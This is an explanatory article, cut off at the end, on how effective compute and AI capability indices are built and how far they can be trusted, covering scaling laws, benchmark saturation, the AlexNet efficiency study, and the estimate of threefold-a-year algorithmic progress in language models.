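# Effective compute and AI capability indices: how they were built and whether they hold up

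## Why AI progress has to be measured with constructed numbers

Effective compute and AI capability indices are numbers that researchers build to track how fast AI is improving. Effective compute combines the amount of computation that goes into a model with an estimate of how efficiently the developer uses it. A capability index merges a model's results on many tests into one score. AI companies refer to these numbers in their safety policies, and forecasters use them to estimate how soon AI might transform the economy.

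No instrument measures effective compute or AI capability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability a "construct", the social-science term for a theoretical quantity that can't be measured the way a person's height can. Researchers can count the operations in a training run and the correct answers on a test, but they need assumptions to get from those counts to a statement such as "AI methods became three times more efficient this year". Most disputes about the resulting figures are about those assumptions.

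### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model it depends mainly on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes during training. Predicting one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put the total at about six operations per parameter per token:

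C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

Outsiders often don't know N or D. In those cases the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, estimates compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days to train. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, the total comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The error can be large when details are scarce. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 falls into the widest grade because its estimate rests on second-hand reporting. For some models Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and it warns users to exclude those entries from any study of how scores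 depend on compute, since that would be circular.

Such errors matter less for the long trend than for comparisons between models of similar age. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI puts one of the largest runs, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenfold error is small compared with 10,000-fold growth, but it can be larger than the difference between two models released a few months apart.

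Compute is a useful measure of progress because results follow it closely. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). The loss fell smoothly as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. With a well-chosen model size and enough data, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and twice the compute cuts it by a little over 3%. The regularity of these small gains lets researchers estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

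Each such curve belongs to a particular training recipe, however, and recipes change. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, which means by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting, the learning-rate schedule, that the earlier team had kept the same for every run. Their formula for the loss L gives model size and data a term each:

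L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human text isn't fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. As a check, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as for Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

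### Effective compute

Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same number of operations to train. Effective compute is an attempt to express the difference in their performance in the same units as training compute.

An invented example shows how it works. Suppose an old method needs 9 units of compute to reach a certain score, and a new method reaches that score with 3. The compute-equivalent gain of the new method is 3, because it needs a third of the compute. A developer who spends 10 units on the new method then has an effective compute of 30, on the reasoning that the old method, here the reference algorithm, would need 30 units to do as well. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives the same definition in general form:

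effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Researchers usually call growth in the efficiency gain over time "algorithmic progress". The name is slightly misleading, as the essay points out, because better training data also lowers the compute a model needs, and most estimates cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

The definition relies on a strong claim about AI, that a model's capability depends only on the product of its training compute and an efficiency multiplier. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes this as Y = F(AC), where A is the efficiency multiplier, C is training compute and Y is a measure of capability (in this case the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time). Tripling A therefore has the same effect on capability as tripling C.

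Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that methods had become 25 times more efficient over the same period. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. To explain this figure, they asked the reader to imagine scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Nobody has done this, and Hernandez and Brown described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

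The invented example extrapolates in the same way. The factor of 3 came from comparing 3 units with 9, so the statement about 30 units is true only if the factor is still 3 at that larger scale. In general, effective compute assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, the old and new methods would then appear as parallel lines.

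If the new method's line is steeper, its advantage grows with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines this possibility through training experiments. Suppose the factor is 3 for the old score but 5 for the score that the new method reaches with 10 units of compute. The effective compute of those 10 units is then 50. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* observes that the question "how much better is the new method?" also has two answers in this case. The new method could match the old one with 3 times less compute, while the old method would need 5 times more to match the new one. People often treat these two factors as the same quantity.

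### Benchmarks and saturation

All of this requires a way to tell whether two models have reached the same result. Loss on a fixed body of text works for some purposes, but few people outside the field care how well a model predicts Wikipedia. Most comparisons use benchmarks, which are tests with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule.

Benchmark scores are hard to use for tracking AI progress over time. Hernandez and Brown noted that tests use different units, and that equal steps on one test may not be equal achievements. For example, a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% removes slightly less than half of the errors, while another five-point rise, from 94.99% to 99.99%, removes all but one in 500. Scores also don't show whether an improvement came from a better method or a bigger budget.

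Tests also become less useful as machines master them. According to Hernandez and Brown, machines took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, 7 years on ImageNet, a test of classifying photographs, and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The pattern has continued, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for language models as "created and solved with clockwork regularity."

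A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, then computed a saturation index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

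The count of "nearly half" depends heavily on one choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If a test has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, their method treats it as a test of 100 questions and gives an index of about 0.8, which is high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions gives an index of practically zero. When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

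Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, and the index's upward trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation either, though only 4 of the 60 tests were private. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, because if a test is sound, it may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

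In other cases the problem is the scoring. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results from eight benchmarks for AI agents, most of which reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the top ten systems have different contest scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a re-run of another benchmark, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity that pass/fail scoring discards. Finer scoring could keep such tests useful for longer, though it helps less with tests whose answers are simply right or wrong.

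Anyone studying a decade of AI progress therefore has only short, disconnected series of test scores. Models from 2019 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, and nearly all of today's models get full marks on tests that could separate the 2019 models.

### Three ways to build a measure

One response is to fix a level of performance and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and looked for later networks that matched it with less compute. This approach requires little theory, but few models land close to any one performance level, so the trend is often estimated from only a handful of them. The Epoch AI essay gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the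 training compute. As an annual rate, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold. The estimate also depends on which performance level is chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* shows that, for image classification, estimates of how long the required compute takes to halve differ about tenfold between accuracy thresholds.

A statistical model can use every data point, whatever its performance level. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few collections of text that researchers had used for many years. They then adjusted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later models. The calendar year stands in for better methods, and the speed at which parameters and tokens gain value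 gives the rate of algorithmic progress. This approach relies on assumptions about how loss depends on parameters, tokens and the year. One is that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which one of the paper's authors calls "clearly false" in the Epoch AI essay.

Capability indices estimate a model's hidden ability from many test scores, without using compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, treats each model as having an ability and each benchmark as having a difficulty, much as item response theory does for pupils and exam questions. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if a chain of other models and tests connects them, so the series can continue after any single benchmark saturates. Although the method used no information about dates or compute, the estimated abilities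 rose in a roughly straight line over time. The scale's units are arbitrary, so a ten-point gain means little until someone links it to a real-world outcome.

### What it means for a measure to hold up

Psychologists met the same difficulty long ago with traits such as personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies their vocabulary to language models. Its central term is construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers intend. A measure of AI progress must pass four tests to have construct validity.

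1. **The number survives new data and corrected methods.** An estimate that changes severalfold when researchers add a year of models or repair a statistical flaw was never as precise as it looked.

2. **Independent methods agree.** Psychologists call this convergent validity. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share inputs, and many estimates of AI progress draw on the same figures for training compute.

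3. **The trend predicts later models.** With enough freedom in the formula, a curve will fit almost any past. An out-of-sample test, which compares the trend with results that played no part in fitting it, is harder to pass.

4. **The number tracks something people care about**, such as useful work or dangerous abilities. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that fail to carry over to real use. The Epoch AI essay takes this as a reason for slightly more doubt about fast progress, and only slightly, because models do generalize to some extent. A developer who trained hard enough toward the tests in an index could keep its trend exactly on course while the models became no more useful.

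## The first measure: the falling cost of matching AlexNet

In 2020 Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI measured how far the training compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen. They chose AlexNet because its win in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the interest in neural networks, and because researchers still used ImageNet years later, which gave Hernandez and Brown a long trend to study.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that every team in the contest trained on the same set of roughly 1.2 million hand-labelled images in 1,000 categories, and that the organisers scored all entries on the same held-out images. A network may offer five labels for each image, and its top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which one of the five is right. The 2010 winner failed on 28.2% of images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that AlexNet failed on 16.4%, about 11 percentage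 points better than its rivals in 2012.

### Counting operations

Hernandez and Brown re-trained most of the networks themselves from open-source code, largely with the settings that came with it. The open-source AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, somewhat below the 83.0% in the original paper, and they used 79.1% as the threshold. For each later network they counted the epochs (passes through the training images) that it needed to get there, and then calculated:

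training compute = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

The 3 covers one unit of work for the prediction and two for the correction that follows. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations to classify an image and trained for 90 epochs of 1.28 million images, which comes to 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion operations per image and passed the threshold after 4 epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is 44 times less. Six networks held the record at some point:

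| Network | Date | Epochs to threshold | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
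| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

GoogLeNet saved compute by training for far fewer epochs than AlexNet, although each epoch took 2.6 times as much. The ShuffleNets saved it mainly by using less per epoch. Newer networks were not always more efficient. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach the threshold. The trend describes the network that needed the least compute at each date, and a typical network from the same year could need far more.

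### From a factor of 44 to a halving time

The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet equals log₂(44) = 5.46 halvings. AlexNet and EfficientNet are 84 months apart, so these two networks alone give an average of 84 / 5.46 = 15.4 months per halving. Fitting a straight line to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the 16 that Hernandez and Brown reported. At that rate, training efficiency rises 68% a year.

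They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over seven years, that is 3.5 doublings, or a factor of 11. Better methods had therefore cut the cost of matching AlexNet by more than chips improving at that rate would have. The two gains multiply, because training needs fewer operations and each operation is cheaper.

The factor of 44 depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and barely improved in the remaining 28. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30. The halving time would have risen only from 15.4 to about 17 months, because it depends on the logarithm of that factor.

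The learning-rate schedule, which controls how large a correction the network makes at each step, mattered more. With the standard schedule, many networks crossed the threshold at exactly epoch 31, when the rate dropped tenfold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed out the drop, measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold with no meaningful change in final accuracy. A fourfold gain equals two halvings of the compute required, and the whole trend contains fewer than six. Further tuning might have raised measured efficiency again, since developers usually tune a network for its final accuracy and not for how quickly it matches AlexNet's.

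### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown also made rough estimates for other tasks, each from just two systems. In English-to-French translation, they compared Seq2Seq with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Transformer's whole training run took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The compute needed therefore fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. The Transformer also matched GNMT, a stronger translation system, with a ninth of the compute about a year later.

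The game-playing results cover even shorter periods. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at Go with 8 times less compute about a year later. OpenAI needed 5 times less compute when it retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 two months after the original, but updates to the game had increased the original's compute by an unknown amount. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that these two cases reflect single research groups and not a whole field. All the tasks had also attracted heavy investment and were known for rapid progress, so they are weak evidence of the trend on neglected problems or ones where progress is slow.

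A second ImageNet threshold gives uncertain support to the main result. For the 92.9% accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to the main result of 16 months. But OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of record results, gives compute figures of 17 units for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the more efficient network that matched it. Their ratio is 23, although the list also gives the gain as 10. A ratio of 23 would put the halving time at about a year.

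### What a single threshold leaves out

The measurement can start only with the first system to reach the threshold, which was AlexNet. The 2010 winner's top-5 accuracy was 71.8%, and AlexNet's closest rivals in 2012 reached roughly 73%, so there is no earlier figure for the compute needed to reach 79.1%. The factor of 44 therefore excludes AlexNet's own improvement on previous methods, which was probably the largest of all. When OpenAI announced the results, it said such breakthroughs might cut the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to "merely high".

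Hernandez and Brown used the game of Go to illustrate the size of this omission. They wrote that scaling up DQN, an earlier system that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo "could easily have needed 1000x or more" compute. They suggested that new abilities might represent a hundredfold efficiency gain or more, and that 44 might be a serious underestimate for image classification. Nobody has run the old methods at such scales, so these numbers are informed guesses. For some old methods, no finite amount of compute might be enough, in which case the efficiency gain would have no meaningful numerical value.

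The halving time also depends on the accuracy threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated it for several levels of top-1 accuracy, a stricter score that counts only the network's first guess. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months (about 20 days) for 88%. An easy target makes better methods look less important because older networks can reach it with modestly more compute, whereas they may be unable to reach a hard target with any realistic amount of compute. But most of the more than tenfold spread comes from the 88% level, which was at the limit of what models could do. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third.

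Some of the measured progress may be adaptation to ImageNet itself. Replying to readers of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2022 paper, one of the paper's researchers called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" for judging vision models. The team had used it because better tests were too new to have results for old models. The researcher also pointed to experiments in which training a network to resist deliberately misleading images lowered its ImageNet score but helped it on more varied tasks.

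Counting operations also leaves out time and money. EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth as many operations per image as ResNet-50, but *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) found that it classified slightly fewer images per second on the same graphics chip (510, compared with 536 for ResNet-50). *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) also found that a ResNet variant trained 2.7 times faster than a larger EfficientNet despite using 1.8 times as many operations. Prices can also fall much faster than operation counts. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, helped by better hardware, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips.

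OpenAI planned to keep updating its list of efficiency records, but the latest entry is still EfficientNet. By 2017 the winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen below 2.5%, and the organisers retired the classification track. After that, few developers had reason to look for ways to reach 79.1% accuracy with less compute.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's regression

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted an estimate that did not hang on one threshold. They collected results for roughly a hundred vision models as the original papers had reported them, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from its training compute, its number of training images and its year. With their estimates filled in, the formula is:

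accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The formula expresses compute and the number of images as multiples of what AlexNet used. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and because the formula multiplies the two results, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The formula again uses the year as a proxy for better methods.

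In the line for C, doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln(2), or 0.107, to C, and a year of better methods adds 0.159. Better methods therefore take 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months, to add as much as a doubling of compute. To see how much this doubling time depended on the particular models in their collection, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

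The interval is wide because there is too little data for such a flexible formula. Very different coefficients fit almost equally well. Without mild starting assumptions about their size, about 5% of the resampled fits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant pace of progress because they had too few models to estimate one for each year, so their result is an average over the period and doesn't show that progress was steady.

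### Compute-saving and data-saving progress

Better methods can raise accuracy by getting more out of each operation or each image. In the formula, the first effect is the year's contribution to C and the second is its contribution to D. The contribution to D is small, and its interval, from −0.036 to 0.089, includes zero.

To express these effects as shares of progress, Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. They started from an older model and changed its year, compute and data to those of a newer one, one at a time. The credit for each change depends on the order, so they averaged over all six orders. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving methods accounted for 60% of the progress, data-saving methods for 5% and extra compute for 35%. Across all the pairs of models they examined, compute-saving methods accounted for roughly four to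 eleven times as much progress as data-saving ones. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI attributes about 45% of overall progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

The estimate of the data-saving share deserves the least trust. More than half of the models used the same training set, as the researcher on LessWrong acknowledged, so there was little variation in data for fitting the formula. The labels can also mislead. Erdil and Besiroglu use "data" to mean the number of different images, so they count learning from the same images in fewer passes as a saving in compute. Hernandez and Brown called this "data efficiency". Fewer passes account for a factor of 22 in EfficientNet's gain of 44, and less compute per pass accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

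### Whether 9 months and 16 months agree

Sixteen months lies well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe their result as consistent with the earlier one. However, the interval is so wide that almost any plausible answer would have been consistent with it. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a doubling time of 8.95 months implies a gain of about 670-fold, compared with the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured. The ends of the interval imply gains of 13 million-fold and 10-fold. The 2022 study also does not firmly establish that algorithms improved faster than Moore's law, since its interval includes a two-year doubling time.

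Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their central estimate was shorter than 16 months, and neither is fully convincing. The first was AlexNet's low accuracy. But their own halving time for 60% top-1 accuracy, slightly below the 63% they give for AlexNet, is 7.7 months, less than half of 16. The second was that modern re-implementations benefit from better software libraries. Faster libraries save time, but both teams estimated compute mostly by counting operations, which a faster library doesn't reduce. Better default settings could still have helped the re-trained AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown suspected that their version started from better initial values than the original.

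The studies also measured different things. Hernandez and Brown followed the record-holders at one accuracy level, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated an average trend across published models at many levels. Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded re-implementations, which supplied most of the earlier data, and models designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet. Excluding the automated designs explains little of the difference between the studies' results, because Hernandez and Brown's trend without EfficientNet is still a 25-fold gain by June 2018, or a halving time of about 16 months.

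Both studies indicate that the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet accuracy fell substantially every year. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval corresponds to an annual gain of between 1.4-fold and 10-fold, and the researcher on LessWrong advised against using such point estimates to forecast AI timelines. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, nevertheless uses a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, based on the vision study and on Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models. It infers a 10,000-fold gain since 2014 and describes another 10,000-fold gain as more likely than not.

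## Effective compute for language models: the estimate of threefold gains a year

The widely used figure of "3× a year" comes from Ho and colleagues, who extended Erdil and Besiroglu's regression approach from images to text. They concluded that the training compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is 1.5 halvings a year, which gives a yearly gain of 2^1.5, or roughly 3×.

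The study appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and as a revised paper at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The revision changed most of the numbers, and both sets still circulate.

### The models and the tests

Ho and colleagues searched for papers that reported how well a language model predicts the text in three standard collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank. Such papers usually report perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

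The researchers found about 410 models in 226 papers. Roughly 231 of the models had all the data the analysis needed, namely perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and size of the training data. The researchers kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. Somewhat under half of the models were transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

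These were small models by current standards. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50,000 times the top of that range.

Perplexities from different papers are only roughly comparable. Switching from whole words to word fragments cut the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut another model's perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods lower perplexity by about 10% a year, so either change had a larger effect than three years of progress. They argue that such differences mostly add noise or happen once, and are too small to produce a 10% improvement every year. They also calculated that growth in context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, lowered the loss by 10–60% as much as all algorithmic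 progress did.

### Effective parameters and effective data

In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Ho and colleagues replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of data D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates in the value of a parameter and of a token. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives the version that they fitted to the data:

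L = E + (A/N^α) × exp(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

In this version α_year equals α × g_N, and β_year equals β × g_D. The growth rates are therefore ratios of fitted coefficients: g_N = α_year/α and g_D = β_year/β. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and its doubling time in years is:

doubling time = ln(2) / (α_year/α + β_year/β)

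The published coefficients are α = 0.083, α_year = −0.001, β = 0.030 and β_year = 0.038. They give g_N = −0.01 and g_D = 1.27, so effective compute grows at a rate of about 1.26 a year and doubles every 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the models and reported the median doubling time, 6.1 months.

Taken literally, these coefficients mean that each year a token counted for about 3.5 times as much as the year before, while parameters gained nothing. But α_year and β_year tend to move in opposite directions across the resampled fits, so the data constrain the total gain much better than its split between tokens and parameters. In the 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho added that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of the gains to parameters instead.

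The total is sensitive too, because calculating it involves dividing a small number by β, which is also small. The 90% interval for β runs from 0.020 to 0.050. If the other coefficients stay fixed, those values correspond to gains of 6.6× and 2.1× a year.

### Choosing among 90 formulas

Many other formulas would have been reasonable. Ho and colleagues tried 15, which differed in whether each text collection had its own constants or exponents, and whether better methods made better use of parameters, data or both. They combined each formula with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, which gave 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they removed one model, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the removed model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

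Their preferred formula gives each text collection its own A and B but uses the same exponents and rate of progress for all of them. It leaves out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. One other formula predicted slightly better, but it had two more parameters and produced a separate rate of progress for each text collection.

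This procedure is a weaker check than an out-of-sample test on later models. The data usually include other models from the same years as the held-out model, and sometimes from the same paper, so a formula can score well even if it can't predict the performance of later models.

Formulas in which the exponents changed over time fit the data nearly as well, explaining 88–91% of the variation. The data therefore can't show whether better methods multiply compute by a constant factor or help more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues from training experiments that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of ignoring the second possibility.

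Ho and colleagues also varied other choices while keeping the preferred formula's basic structure:

| Variation | Median doubling time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.9× |
| Estimate E instead of leaving it out | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| Adjust for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 4.5× |
| Use only models trained on the collection's own training text | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| Use all models from each paper and allow for their similarity | 4.5 | 6.3× |
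| Count repeated passes over the data in D | 3.0 | 16× |
| Count repeated passes, with less weight on later ones | 3.4 | 11.5× |

All of these variations give faster progress than 3× a year. The largest change comes from changing the definition of D. In the main analysis, D is the size of the training set, however many times the model goes through it. But training compute depends on every token processed, including repeats, and some of the papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. If newer models make fewer passes, they save compute, and the main analysis doesn't include that saving.

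Ho and colleagues had good reason to distrust the 16×, since a model learns less from each repeated pass over its data. The estimate also becomes unstable. Many papers omit the number of passes, and when the team assumed a single pass for those papers, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from −7.3 to 20.2 months. That range includes negative doubling times, which would mean that methods were getting worse.

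### From months to yearly factors

The published paper's main estimate is a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every 22 months is a gain of 1.5× a year, and halving every 2 months is a gain of 64× a year. The preprint's interval was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year, and Ho and colleagues still give that narrower range in their online summary.

Those two headlines aren't directly comparable. The preprint's came from the preferred formula alone, while the published one comes from pooling the results of many formulas. Ho and colleagues give 95% intervals for both approaches in both versions:

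| Version | Median (months) | 95% interval (months) | Gain per year at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Preprint, pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 1.6× to 256× |
| Published, preferred formula | 6.1 | 2.4–14.8 | 1.8× to 32× |
| Published, pooled | 7.5 | 0.9–24.6 | 1.4× to about 10,000× |

The slow end of the range hardly changed between the preprint and the published version, but the fast end became far more extreme. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the very fast rates and report them for transparency. They attribute the changes to correcting errors after a review of the data and to pooling the specifications differently. The preprint combined the ten specifications that predicted best, several of which could share one formula. The published version takes one specification from each formula, so it includes more disagreement.

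Parker Whitfill, a researcher who also criticised the study's method, found a bug in its code. According to the Epoch AI essay, this "didn't change the numbers very much", and the wider interval comes from the updated data. The table suggests that the choice of interval to quote also mattered, since the preprint's pooled interval already reached 256×. The essay lists 1.5× to 64× as a 95% interval, but it is the published 90% interval.

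A more direct check gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues compared models with about the same perplexity as Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and found that the compute used to train them halved every 11.7 months, a gain of 2.0× a year. For models at about the perplexity of ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. Each trend rests on only a handful of models, and the team put little weight on either. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's perplexity and 5.9 and 6.9 months for two other perplexity levels.

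### Where the 22,000-fold total comes from

Other researchers often cite the study for a total gain of 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for example, gives this as the gain between 2012 and 2023. Those dates don't fit the headline rate of 2.83× a year, which would give a gain of about 93,000-fold over eleven years.

The total covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues started in 2014 because the earliest model in their collection with known training compute dates from that year. They used the pooled median doubling time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 doublings in nine years, or a total gain of about 22,000× (2^14.4). Spreading the same total over eleven years gives 2.5× a year instead of 3.0×.

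Over such a period, small differences in the doubling time greatly change the total gain. The preprint gives the same total of 22,000, although its pooled median of 7.8 months would give only about 15,000. The published paper's preferred formula, with a doubling time of 6.1 months, would give about 210,000. The ends of the 90% interval would give gains of 30-fold and 18 quadrillion-fold.

Nobody has observed a gain of this size. Ho and colleagues call the calculation a naive extrapolation and note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because early researchers rarely trained models with enough compute to allow such a comparison. They also offer no compelling evidence that today's methods would let a tiny model match one thousands of times larger. Some newer methods may help little, or not at all, at small scale.

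### How much came from compute

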